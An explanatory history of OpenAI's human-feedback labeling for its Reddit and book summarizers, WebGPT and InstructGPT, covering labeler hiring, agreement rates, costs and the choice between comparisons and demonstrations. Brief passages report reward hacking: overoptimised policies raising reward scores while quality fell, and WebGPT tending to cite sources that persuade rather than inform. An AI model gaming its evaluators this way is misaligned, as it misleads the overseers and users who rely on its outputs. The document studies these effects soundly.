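In 2019 OpenAI had Scale AI recruit and check labelers, and OpenAI's summarization models learned to copy from the source text. OpenAI's later blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* says labelers in that project "often gave high ratings to summaries we thought were average". For the follow-up project described in the post, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in batches and trained and supervised the labelers themselves.

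The researchers used only Reddit posts for training because the first three sentences of a news article already make a summary that is hard to beat. Their filtered dataset has about 123,000 posts of up to roughly 385 words, and about two-thirds of the posts are on relationships. Each comes with the poster's own summary of about 18 to 36 words, which served as the reference. The researchers defined a good summary as one they would judge to be good, so under that definition a labeler who disagrees with them is making a mistake. They hired labelers because they could not do enough comparisons on their own.

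### The quality procedure

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few labelers to do the same. They discussed the disagreements and drafted instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They give no fixed rule for trading off these qualities and tell labelers to expect to learn how through practice and feedback.

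New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some items, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who met the standards for speed and agreement stayed on. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than per comparison, which removed most of the incentive to take shortcuts.

Before seeing a post, labelers wrote notes that the paper calls "naive interpretations". These helped expose ambiguous summaries, because ambiguity is easy to miss for someone who already knows the story. Labelers then read the post and marked their choice on the nine-point confidence scale.

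One record that Stiennon and colleagues released concerns a car crash. The poster's car slid two or three meters, and the poster wants an investigation into the other driver's speed. A model's summary turned the distance into "2-3m damage to my car". The labeler's note on that summary wonders whether fast driving caused the accident, and the note on the poster's own summary reads "Unclear what happened." After reading the post, the labeler chose the poster's summary with a score of 8. (Labelers could edit their notes afterwards, so some may not be pure first impressions.)

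Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to calculate how often labelers agreed, and showed labelers where they disagreed so they could improve. From time to time, the researchers also did the task again and compared their choices with each labeler's. For each labeler, they worked out a confidence level above which they expected the labeler to agree with the researchers 80% of the time, and they used only labels above that level to choose between reward models.

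Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher on a video call. OpenAI dismissed the weakest labelers and kept good ones for the whole project. Because the standards of long-serving labelers can drift, OpenAI included in most batches comparisons between the posters' own summaries and those of a supervised model, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. The share of choices going to each kind of summary stayed roughly constant.

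The procedure became stricter as the project went on, so the earliest labels had the least checking. OpenAI used the same techniques in 2021 for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*.

### About 80 people and 64,832 comparisons

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (Chatterjee, Sonawane and colleagues, 2025) counts 76 annotators and 21,111 posts in the released data, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure. OpenAI thanked 36 contractors by name in its paper. In an optional, anonymous survey answered by 21 contractors, 62% were women and about 85% had a university degree. American was the most common nationality (45%), followed by Filipino (30%). These figures are a rough guide because only about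 a quarter of the workforce responded.

A small group of labelers did much of the work. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) uses the five busiest labelers in the training data, who each made at least 5,373 comparisons, or at least 26,865 in total. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) counts only 23,299 for the ten busiest, so the two papers must use different selections of the data. Even so, those ten made 61% of the comparisons made by the busiest forty. A careful or careless person in that group could affect the reward model far more than an average labeler could.

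The project's headline figure is 64,832 comparisons, each a choice between two summaries. It was hard to find at first. In NeurIPS's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), the machine-learning conference's published reviews of the paper, one reviewer asks whether readers have to add up a column in the appendix. In the final version that column comes to 64,709, and it also shows how the labels accumulated:

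| Reward model | Total comparisons used | Added since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 |
| Second | 41,914 | 31,124 |
| Third | 47,145 | 5,231 |
| Final | 64,709 | 17,564 |

In 44% of the comparisons in the final set, the poster had written one of the two summaries. Another 8,293 comparisons, nearly half of the last round, each paired two summaries from the same policy, drawn from two policies trained against the third reward model. Labelers needed to see such output because experiments had shown that light training against that reward model improved the summaries, but with enough training, its scores rose while labelers' opinions of the summaries fell.

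Stiennon and colleagues say the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". Two thousand hours would average 111 seconds per comparison, and 5,000 hours would average 278 seconds. At 240 words a minute, reading one of the longest posts and its two summaries takes nearly two minutes, so for those posts 111 seconds would leave no time to write notes. The final evaluations required labels beyond those in the training set.

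OpenAI did not publish the wage or the total cost. At an illustrative $15 an hour, 2,000 to 5,000 hours would cost $30,000 to $75,000, or 46 cents to $1.16 per comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that each pair people labeled cost 10 to 70 cents and took 10 seconds to five minutes.

### How often labelers and researchers agreed

The paper gives several agreement rates, measured on different sets of comparisons.

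| Who is compared | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | Two summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model | 77% ± 2 |
| Two researchers | The same | 73% ± 4 |
| A researcher and a labeler | Training data, estimated average | 73% ± 3 |
| Two labelers | Training data | 72% |
| A researcher and a labeler | Main final evaluation | 73% ± 3 |
| Two labelers | Main final evaluation | 73% ± 2 |

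The first two figures are from the paper's main text and cover the type of comparison that researchers had labeled most often. Labelers appear to agree with researchers more often than researchers agree with each other, but the difference is within the margin of error. All the researcher-labeler rates leave out comparisons where either person had no preference, which probably raises the rates somewhat.

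These figures are much better than those from 2019, when an author and a labeler agreed on only 38% of Reddit items. The 2019 task was a choice among four, where chance agreement is 25%, so 38% is 17% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The 2020 task compared pairs, where chance agreement is 50%, so 77% is 54% of the way. On the same scale, agreement between researchers hardly changed, from 48% in 2019 to 46% in 2020. The summaries differed between the two projects, but the gap between labelers and researchers had largely closed.

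Researchers and labelers agreed on about 65% to 85% of comparisons. Agreement was lowest when the least proficient labelers compared two varied outputs of one RLHF-trained policy, and highest when the most proficient compared a supervised model's output with the poster's summary. Researchers agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time. Better models made the work harder, and agreement between two labelers fell from 71% on summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model to 60% (±6 points) on those from the RLHF model of the same size.

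Researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons with each other. Much of their initial disagreement must have come from details that one of them had missed or criteria they had not settled, since firm differences of taste would have remained after the discussion. However, some of the increase may have come from researchers deferring to their colleagues. Discussing all 64,832 comparisons would have cost far more than labeling them once.

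### More labels or better ones

Stiennon and colleagues found that majority votes agreed with researchers more often than individual labelers did. On training comparisons that enough labelers had judged, the majority choice of three labelers matched the researchers' 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeler. On the supervised model's summaries, agreement was 84% for groups of at least three and 78% for individuals.

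However, the same amount of work would have covered only about 21,600 comparisons with three labels each, so the team kept to one label for most comparisons.

The paper's scaling experiment suggests what the extra coverage was worth. The team trained reward models with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, then tested how often they predicted labelers' choices on new items. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, so tripling it would add about 1.7:

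1.1 × log₂(3) ≈ 1.7

The 1.7-point difference is smaller than the five points gained from majority votes, but it measures how well the reward model predicts labels, while the five points measure how well the labels match the researchers' own. A reward model averages over many labels, which can cancel out some individual errors even without majority votes. The paper reports no reward model trained on majority labels, so it doesn't show which use of the money was better.

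Enlarging the reward model helped more than adding labels. Doubling its parameters added about 1.8 points, as much as collecting roughly three times as many comparisons. At these rates, going from 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters adds about 4.3 points. Matching that with labels alone would take about 15 times as many comparisons, or nearly a million. That is well beyond the range the team tested, but it shows why OpenAI would spend on larger models once it had tens of thousands of decent labels.

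Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but removing them made the reward model worse. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve it either. OpenAI had already screened and trained its labelers and dismissed some of them, so even the weaker labels probably contained useful information. This does not apply to unscreened data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set brought almost no gain, while curated pairs kept improving its reward models.

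### Better labelers and better models

Labelers preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times larger 43% of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, the figure was about 70%, or 65% after a correction for length. Labelers tended to favor longer summaries, although the instructions asked for short ones, and the models learned to write close to the maximum length.

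The Reddit labels were also useful for news summaries. The larger reward model, trained without any news labels, agreed with labelers on news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). In 2019, OpenAI had collected separate labels for Reddit and for news.

As in 2019, the same pool of labelers produced the training data and the final evaluation. This time the researchers also judged some of the evaluation comparisons. They agreed with the labelers 73% of the time, which makes a large hidden difference between the two groups' standards less likely.

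The copying did not return. Measured by shared word pairs, 46% of the larger RLHF model's text overlapped with the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model of the same size. Better labeling may not be the only reason. The new models were larger than GPT-2, and RLHF training began from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries, a step that had greatly reduced copying on its own in 2019.

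One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the team had tested its claim that offline feedback was better than online feedback. The paper contains no such test, and the team changed the models, the timing and the labelers' training together. Another reviewer did not consider a close relationship with labelers a good contribution, but later raised the paper's score from 2 to 6.

In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the reference summary 97% of the time. With the 2020 labelers, simple extracts from Reddit posts did badly. This change is some evidence about the labelers. Better models can't explain it because the extracts and reference summaries were both existing text, but stricter filtering of the reference summaries may explain part of it.

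On news articles, the 2020 labelers still favored the first three sentences, rating them 6.2 out of 7 against 5.5 for the reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues reviewed a sample of 143 cases to see whether this was a mistake. In 20 of them, labelers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference summary. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The researchers judged the labelers' ratings reasonable. Some of the 2019 labelers may also have had good reasons for choosing the opening sentences of news articles.

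### The comparison OpenAI could not afford

Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. A reviewer noted that this put the system out of reach for many researchers. OpenAI argued that RLHF was still more cost-effective than building a larger model, since its small RLHF model beat a much larger supervised one.

That argument leaves out the possibility of having the labelers write high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. The supervised models had learned from summaries posted by Reddit users instead. A fair test would have given labelers as many hours to write summaries as they spent on comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues considered that "prohibitively expensive" and did not run it, so their results can't show that comparisons were the best use of the hours.

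Purpose-written summaries would probably have made a much stronger baseline. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues paid experienced annotators to write ideal summaries of posts from the same dataset. Evaluators preferred these to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time, close to the 70% for OpenAI's larger RLHF model. The figures are only loosely comparable because the two studies used different judges. A model trained on such summaries also might not write as well as the annotators.

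In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided fixed budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons on four tasks, including Reddit summarization. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, it usually worked better to train on some demonstrations first and use most of the examples for comparisons. For summaries, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

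This supports OpenAI's choice, but the study used Reddit users' summaries as its demonstrations, the kind that the paid annotators had easily beaten. It also trained its models directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model, and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. Raghavendra and colleagues estimate from published prices that a human-written demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison. At that ratio, OpenAI could have bought between about 32,000 and 65,000 written summaries with the money it spent on its 64,832 comparisons.

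## Book summaries and web-researched answers, 2021: judgments that take many minutes

In 2020 OpenAI's labelers could read a Reddit post and compare two summaries of it in a few minutes. A summary of a novel is only a few paragraphs long, but a labeler must read the whole novel to judge it directly, which took over 12 hours on average. Factual answers can also be slow to judge, because the labeler may have to research every claim.

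Two OpenAI projects in 2021 tried to make such judgments quicker. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues split each book into passages and had labelers judge one short piece at a time. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues had their model quote web pages to support its answers, so that labelers could check the answers against the quotes.

### Judging a book summary without reading the book

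A simple program cuts the book into passages of about 450 words, and a version of GPT-3 summarizes each one. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text, which the same model summarizes. At higher levels the program joins up to eight summaries at a time, and the process repeats until one summary is left. The model also receives its own summaries of earlier parts of the book as context.

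Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts for *Romeo and Juliet*, taken from OpenAI's online demonstration:

| Level | Summaries | Total words | Average text behind each summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The play itself | | 25,433 | |
| Passages | 72 | 5,809 | 353 words of the play |
| Groups of passages | 7 | 692 | 830 words of summaries |
| Whole play | 1 | 116 | 692 words of summaries |

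The play takes 80 summaries in all. A labeler judging the final one reads 692 words of lower-level summaries, less than 3% of the play's length. The books in the training data were mostly novels and averaged over 100,000 words. A typical one split into about 200 passages, each with its own summary. Those summaries lead to about 20 at the next level, then about three, then one, for a total of roughly 220 per book.

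Labelers compared each summary only with the text directly beneath it. This kept each judgment short, but labelers could miss errors carried up from lower-level summaries. If a passage summary named the wrong murderer, a higher-level summary that repeated the name counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues liked the idea of having labelers use the lower-level summaries as an aid and go back to the book when something looked wrong. They decided against it because it would have complicated both the software and the labelers' task, and because their models could take in only about 1,500 words at a time.

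Some mistakes arise because a passage makes little sense on its own. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. A labeler who saw only the same passage would have trouble catching the mistake. Splitting a book into passages also works badly for details that become important only later, such as clues in a mystery, and for themes that build up from hints too small to appear in any chapter summary.

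### The labelers and their time

Many of the labelers had worked on the Reddit project, and the paper thanks 42 of them by name. OpenAI again paid them by the hour. It often had a second labeler comment in detail on a finished task, and the first labeler could reply.

In 2020, labelers had tended to favor longer summaries. To correct for this, the 2021 instructions asked labelers to imagine that each summary had a word budget equal to its actual length, and to choose the one that used its budget better. Wu and colleagues found that length then had no significant effect on the ratings.

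"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" gives timings for the work on passages. Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 to write a summary and 1.5 to compare two summaries, so a demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took 4. Because most of the comparison time went on reading, labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage, two at a time. Sharing the reading among three comparisons should have cut the time to 2.3 minutes each, but it fell to 1.8, perhaps because the three judgments overlap. The paper also gives rougher figures of 10 to 15 minutes for a demonstration and the same for a set of three comparisons. These presumably reflect the higher levels, where the texts are longer.

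The paper reports about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons combined, without separate totals. The labeling must have taken between 3,000 hours, if all of it was passage comparisons, and 25,000 hours, if all of it was 15-minute demonstrations.

Wu and colleagues estimate that labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books in the same hours. At 13 hours to read and summarize each book, that would take 26,000 hours. The total would be that high only if every label took about as long as a slow demonstration, but many were much quicker comparisons. In 10,000 hours, for example, labelers could have finished only about 770 books.

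### What it cost to test whole summaries

OpenAI still had to pay people to read books to test the method. The researchers chose the 40 most popular books published in 2020, according to Goodreads, because these were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's. The reading and writing alone took over 1,000 hours. Each book had at least 18 model summaries, and if each labeler rated 18, the reading and writing took about 43 minutes per rating.

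The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the models' summaries was better, compared with 72% or 73% for labelers in the Reddit project. However, some of the book summaries came from much weaker models than others, which probably made many of the choices easy.

Summaries of whole books scored well below the summaries at any single level. The model therefore looked better in the short judgments than it did to people who had read the book. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, which OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human-written summary. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. Readers complained most often that the model confused the characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

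Labelers began with the opening passages of each book and moved to higher levels only when those summaries were good enough, because judging summaries of bad summaries would have wasted their time. Models trained only on the cheapest labels, which covered the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and one summary of that group, did about as well on whole books as models trained on labels from every level. One likely reason is that higher-level labels were noisier, since labelers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. But the largest model got worse when trained on more labels from all levels, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why or rule out a bug.

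### Demonstrations and comparisons per hour

Stiennon and colleagues had found it too expensive to have labelers spend as many hours writing summaries as they spent comparing them. Wu and colleagues ran a smaller version of that test, using a 6-billion-parameter model and only the opening passages of books. The same trained labelers did both jobs. At 6.5 minutes for a demonstration and 1.8 for a comparison, the labeling times work out as follows:

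| Training data | Labeling time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 hours | |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 692 hours | About as good as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 hours | |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 hours | Clearly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

A team that already had 5,000 demonstrations could get about the same improvement from another 5,000, which took about 540 hours, or from comparisons, which took about 150. For a team that already had 10,000, comparisons took 300 hours, compared with 1,083 for more demonstrations, and produced a better model. Comparisons had this advantage only once the model could already write passable summaries, so they did not replace the first few thousand demonstrations.

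This is better evidence for comparisons than the Reddit project offered, because trained labelers, not Reddit users, wrote the demonstrations. But it counts only human time, not the computing that reinforcement learning requires. The advantage also depends on how many comparisons labelers made per passage. A demonstration took 3.6 times as long as a comparison when they made three, but would have taken only 1.6 times as long if they had made one. The lower ratio is within the range of one to two that Raghavendra and colleagues estimated from published prices.

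### Web research: about 5,100 hours for 27,757 items

WebGPT answers questions in a paragraph or so, using a text-only web browser. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model, again a version of GPT-3, issues commands to search with Bing, follow links, scroll and copy passages, then writes an answer that cites those passages. GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so labelers first demonstrated them by answering questions in a more convenient version of the same browser. They then compared pairs of answers, most of them written by the model.

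| Work | Number | Average time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 6,209 | About 15 minutes | About 1,550 hours |
| Comparisons | 21,548 | About 10 minutes | About 3,590 hours |

If labelers were paid $15 an hour, a ten-minute comparison would cost $2.50 and all the labeling about $77,000. Ten minutes is about 150 times as long as people took to compare two clips of a simulated robot in 2017.

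Ten freelancers from Upwork provided about a quarter of the data, and 46 contractors from Surge AI, a data-labeling company, provided the rest. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of it. If hours were proportional to the amount of data supplied, those five each worked about 500 hours, or three months full-time, while the other 51 averaged about 50 hours. Because the task was hard, most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree.

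Nakano and colleagues paid candidates for a trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. The researchers also did about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to all the labelers. The full set took a labeler about 17 hours, or about a third of the total for anyone who worked only 50 hours. OpenAI paid these contractors by the hour too.

### What takes ten minutes

In the full procedure, labelers first read the question and can flag it if it makes no sense. They then read the first answer and its sources, and rate how trustworthy the sources are. Next they mark how relevant each claim in the answer is and how well the sources support it. After doing the same for the second answer, they compare the two on unsupported claims, irrelevant material, usefulness and coherence. Finally, they rate which answer is better overall on a five-point scale.

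For most of the project, labelers had to complete every step in only 10% of the tasks and could skip everything except the overall verdict in the rest. The ten-minute average therefore probably understates how long a full comparison took. Training used only the verdict, reduced to better, worse or equal. The researchers tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not make it significantly more accurate.

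Several instructions were meant to make judgments more consistent. The most important was that labelers should not research the claims themselves. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it up or it was common knowledge. The instructions also ranked the criteria for the verdict: unsupported information first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then additional helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material. Nakano and colleagues write that checking claims against sources improves agreement between labelers, but they did not measure agreement under a looser procedure. Dunn (2024), in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, worked through the instructions independently and found them by far the most detailed of any project, though still ambiguous in many cases.

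Researchers and labelers agreed 74% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The rates for Reddit summaries were almost identical but were scored differently. When one person chose an answer and the other called the two equal, Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement, whereas Stiennon and colleagues left such cases out of their researcher-labeler rates. For example, if two people compare 100 pairs of answers, they might both choose an answer in 80 pairs and make the same choice in 64 of those. In the other 20 pairs, one person chooses and the other is neutral. Leaving out the neutral cases gives 80% agreement, and counting them as half gives 74%. The WebGPT rates might have been several points higher under Stiennon and colleagues' method.

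### What the comparisons added to imitation

Nakano and colleagues used the reward model for reinforcement learning and for rejection sampling, in which the language model researches and writes up to 64 answers to a question and the reward model picks the best. Rejection sampling needs no further training. Labelers preferred the answer chosen from 64 to one from the imitation-only model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for an answer from the model trained by reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little to rejection sampling alone.

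The 58% is the better measure of what the comparisons contributed, because rejection sampling also benefits from up to 64 times as much computing per question. More demonstrations might have brought a similar gain, but they would have taken more hours of labeling. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the model's score by about 0.13, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a 58% preference corresponds to a difference of 0.32, or about two and a half doublings. If the trend held that far beyond the data, this would take about 28,000 additional demonstrations and 7,100 hours. The roughly 16,000 comparisons used to train the reward model took about 2,700 hours, and the researchers had collected many of them anyway to evaluate earlier versions.

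Labelers also preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. A model that only imitates its demonstrators would not be expected to exceed 50%, though it might if it were more consistent than they are. This test used the same detailed procedure as the training data, so the model may have scored higher because it had learned that procedure.

A second test avoided that problem by comparing the model's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. The researchers removed the citations from the model's answers and hired new contractors, who received only brief instructions and had to check doubtful claims with a search engine. The contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues give this result less weight because many questions on the forum attract only a few low-effort answers and facts are hard to check without sources.

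### What the contractors thought of the work

OpenAI surveyed its WebGPT contractors three times, once about demonstrations and twice about comparisons. The vast majority said they enjoyed the task, thought the pay was fair and were glad to have done it. A significant minority found it repetitive. The results combine 41 responses per question, some from the same people in different surveys. Only contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks took part, so the results exclude anyone who disliked the work and quit before then.

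The survey also asked whether contractors had come up with shortcuts, but the paper does not report their answers. A question like this might have revealed the suspected copying shortcut of 2019 sooner.

### Dividing the task or asking for evidence

Each method gives labelers an easier question than the one the researchers care about. Labelers on the book project check whether a summary fits a page or two of text that may contain mistakes, while WebGPT labelers check whether the sources the model chose support its claims. Nakano and colleagues did not expect the WebGPT task to be easy to divide into much simpler ones, but they thought it was worth trying.

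Researchers can find out how much the easier question misses in book summaries, because they have the whole text. They can trace a doubtful statement down through the levels to the original passage, or pay someone to read the book. A labeler checking a web answer has no complete text to go back to. If the model quotes three pages that support a claim and leaves out ten that contradict it, the labeler will approve the claim. OpenAI warned in its post on WebGPT that a sufficiently capable model would choose whatever sources people find convincing, and had already seen early signs of this. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, WebGPT found a source and answered that thought alone can make a wish come true.

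Stricter rules about sources may not be enough to prevent this. Dunn looked for false claims that would pass increasingly demanding checks. In the last check, the model had to give several reputable sources and the evaluator had to find another independently. The claim that scientists have conclusively shown precognition, or paranormal knowledge of the future, still passed because an encyclopedia entry, a news article and books by academics all seemed to support it. Dunn was searching for failures, so the example doesn't show how often they occur, and a labeler with some scientific knowledge might have rejected the claim.

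DeepMind also had labelers judge answers with supporting quotes, in its GopherCite and Sparrow projects. Newer models can take in a whole book at once, which largely removes the technical reason for dividing the text. The labor problem remains because only people who know a book well can judge a summary of it, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude 3 beats OpenAI's GPT-4 at text summarization* points out. For factual answers, *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) combines the two approaches and automates the checking. A language model breaks a long answer into individual facts, then runs Google searches to check whether the results support each one. This saves the labeler's ten minutes, but a false claim could still pass if it has as much apparent support as precognition.

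## InstructGPT, 2022: about 40 contractors and 20,000 hours for general instructions

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. In OpenAI's earlier language-model projects, the researchers could write instructions for one kind of output at a time, such as a summary or a sourced answer, but InstructGPT's labelers had to judge answers to whatever OpenAI's customers asked. Most of the requests came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try out OpenAI's models. Labelers sorted the requests by type, and 46% were for a piece of writing, such as a story, an advertisement or an email. Open questions made up 12%, brainstorming 11% and conversation 8%. Only 4% were for a summary, the task that had taken up most of OpenAI's labeling since 2019.

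### Judging a stranger's request

Labelers first had to work out what the customer wanted. Some requests were explicit, such as "Write a story about a wise frog". Others only implied the task, for example by giving two frog stories and leaving room for a third. One of the paper's sample requests, modeled on real ones, reads only "start with where". Labelers had to do their best to infer the intent, and skip requests that were very unclear or needed expertise they lacked. They marked about 8% of the prompts used for rankings as ambiguous. They could not see how the customer planned to use the answer, so they may not have preferred the output the customer needed.

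The contractors then rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered up to 11 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. For nine outputs, this could mean 108 answers. After that, they ranked the outputs, with ties encouraged where two seemed about equally good. The reward model learned only from the rankings.

The researchers wanted outputs to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but these goals can conflict when a customer asks for something harmful. For the training data, they told labelers to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers "really care about". In these evaluations, labelers could still prefer a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the request did not concern a high-stakes matter such as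 medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

Prioritizing harmlessness in training would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests. Ouyang and colleagues left this for later because the right amount of refusal depends on the application, and a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests. As a result, InstructGPT usually followed instructions, even when that could cause harm. When prompted for biased and offensive text, the largest version averaged 0.40 on an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

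Labelers were also instructed to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspect that this unintentionally taught the model to hedge. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately.

About 7% of the ranking prompts contained sensitive material. The researchers first asked labelers whether each output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how a customer would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained sexual or violent content or denigrated a protected group.

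### 33,207 prompts and several hundred thousand pairs

The paper gives its dataset sizes in prompts:

| Training stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers did with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | Wrote an answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | Ranked four to nine outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

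It is easy to mistake the 33,000 in the second row for a number of comparisons, especially since OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post announcing the models, describes the data as comparisons "between two model outputs". At 6 pairs for a ranking of four outputs and 36 for a ranking of nine, the limits are:

33,207 × 6 = 199,242 pairs

33,207 × 36 = 1,195,452 pairs

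The researchers dropped tied pairs, which lowers both figures somewhat. They describe the number of pairs as an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts, which suggests roughly 330,000 pairs, about what rankings of five outputs would produce. Labelers also ranked outputs for another 17,887 prompts, which the researchers kept for validating the reward model during development.

Even the lower limit is three times the 64,832 comparisons in the 2020 Reddit project. But if each ranking counts as one task, InstructGPT's labelers did about 51,000 tasks, including those for validation. That is fewer than in 2020, though each task was much larger.

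Pairs from one ranking also reuse the same texts, which helps explain why the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together. Each of nine outputs appears in eight pairs, so the model saw the same output up to eight times in a single pass. With a prompt's pairs kept together, it scored each output once and learned from all the pairs in one step:

penalty for one prompt = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum of log P(the preferred output beats the other)

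Because the formula divides by the number of pairs, a ranking of nine responses carries no more weight than a ranking of four. The prompt is therefore the natural unit for this dataset, and 33,207 is a reasonable measure of its size, though it counts prompts rather than comparisons.

The table's columns show who wrote the prompts, which can be mistaken for who did the ranking. Contractors did the ranking in both cases. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of how AI companies document this kind of training, Chalkidis (2025) counts about 10,000 ranking prompts from hired labelers and 41,000 from customers, including those for validation, then asks how OpenAI could have collected preferences from customers without giving them guidelines or training.

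Labelers probably wrote less than the figure of 12,725 demonstrations suggests. For many of these, a labeler wrote one instruction with several examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets and their correct labels. A program then turned each example into a separate demonstration, with the other examples as context. The answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens (about 13 words) for labelers' own prompts and about 29 words for customers' prompts.

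Labelers had to write so many prompts because customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 direct instructions. It was built to continue text, so people wrote openings for it to continue. OpenAI trained a first model on the labelers' prompts and answers, released it in January 2021, and told customers who used it that their prompts might be used to train later models. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each customer so that no single business would dominate the data. Labelers also removed personal information from the prompts, which is labeling work that the counts of rankings and demonstrations don't include.

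Most of the ranked outputs came from models trained only on demonstrations, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. In the final stage, the policy answered the 31,144 unlabeled prompts about eight times each, 256,000 times in all, and the reward model scored every answer.

### Selecting and managing the contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Judging requests on any subject required people who would notice when a text might offend or harm someone, so the researchers tested candidates in four ways:

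- Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent or political material. The researchers measured how often the candidates' flags matched their own.
- Candidates ranked several outputs for the same customer prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for a nuanced response. The researchers scored these from 1 to 7.
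- Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. For legal reasons, OpenAI could not hire by demographic group, so it used these answers to build a team that covered many groups.

The cutoffs were 75% agreement for flagging and for rankings, and an average score of 6 for the written answers. These cutoffs were flexible, and the researchers made the final selection by judgment, using anonymized data. (Anthropic screened the crowdworkers for its own assistant much more lightly.)

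Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with full-time labelers. They trained new labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room and revised the instructions when confusing points came up. OpenAI also mentions informal conversations and direct feedback on specific examples. Close contact with a small team made it easier to apply one standard to a wide range of requests, but that standard came from a few dozen people and the researchers who advised them.

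Most items had only one labeler each, to save money. The researchers acknowledge that this made it harder to find requests on which people disagree, where a single model is unlikely to satisfy everyone. They add that the average preference may be the wrong target for some of these requests. For example, if a text mainly affects a minority group, the views of labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

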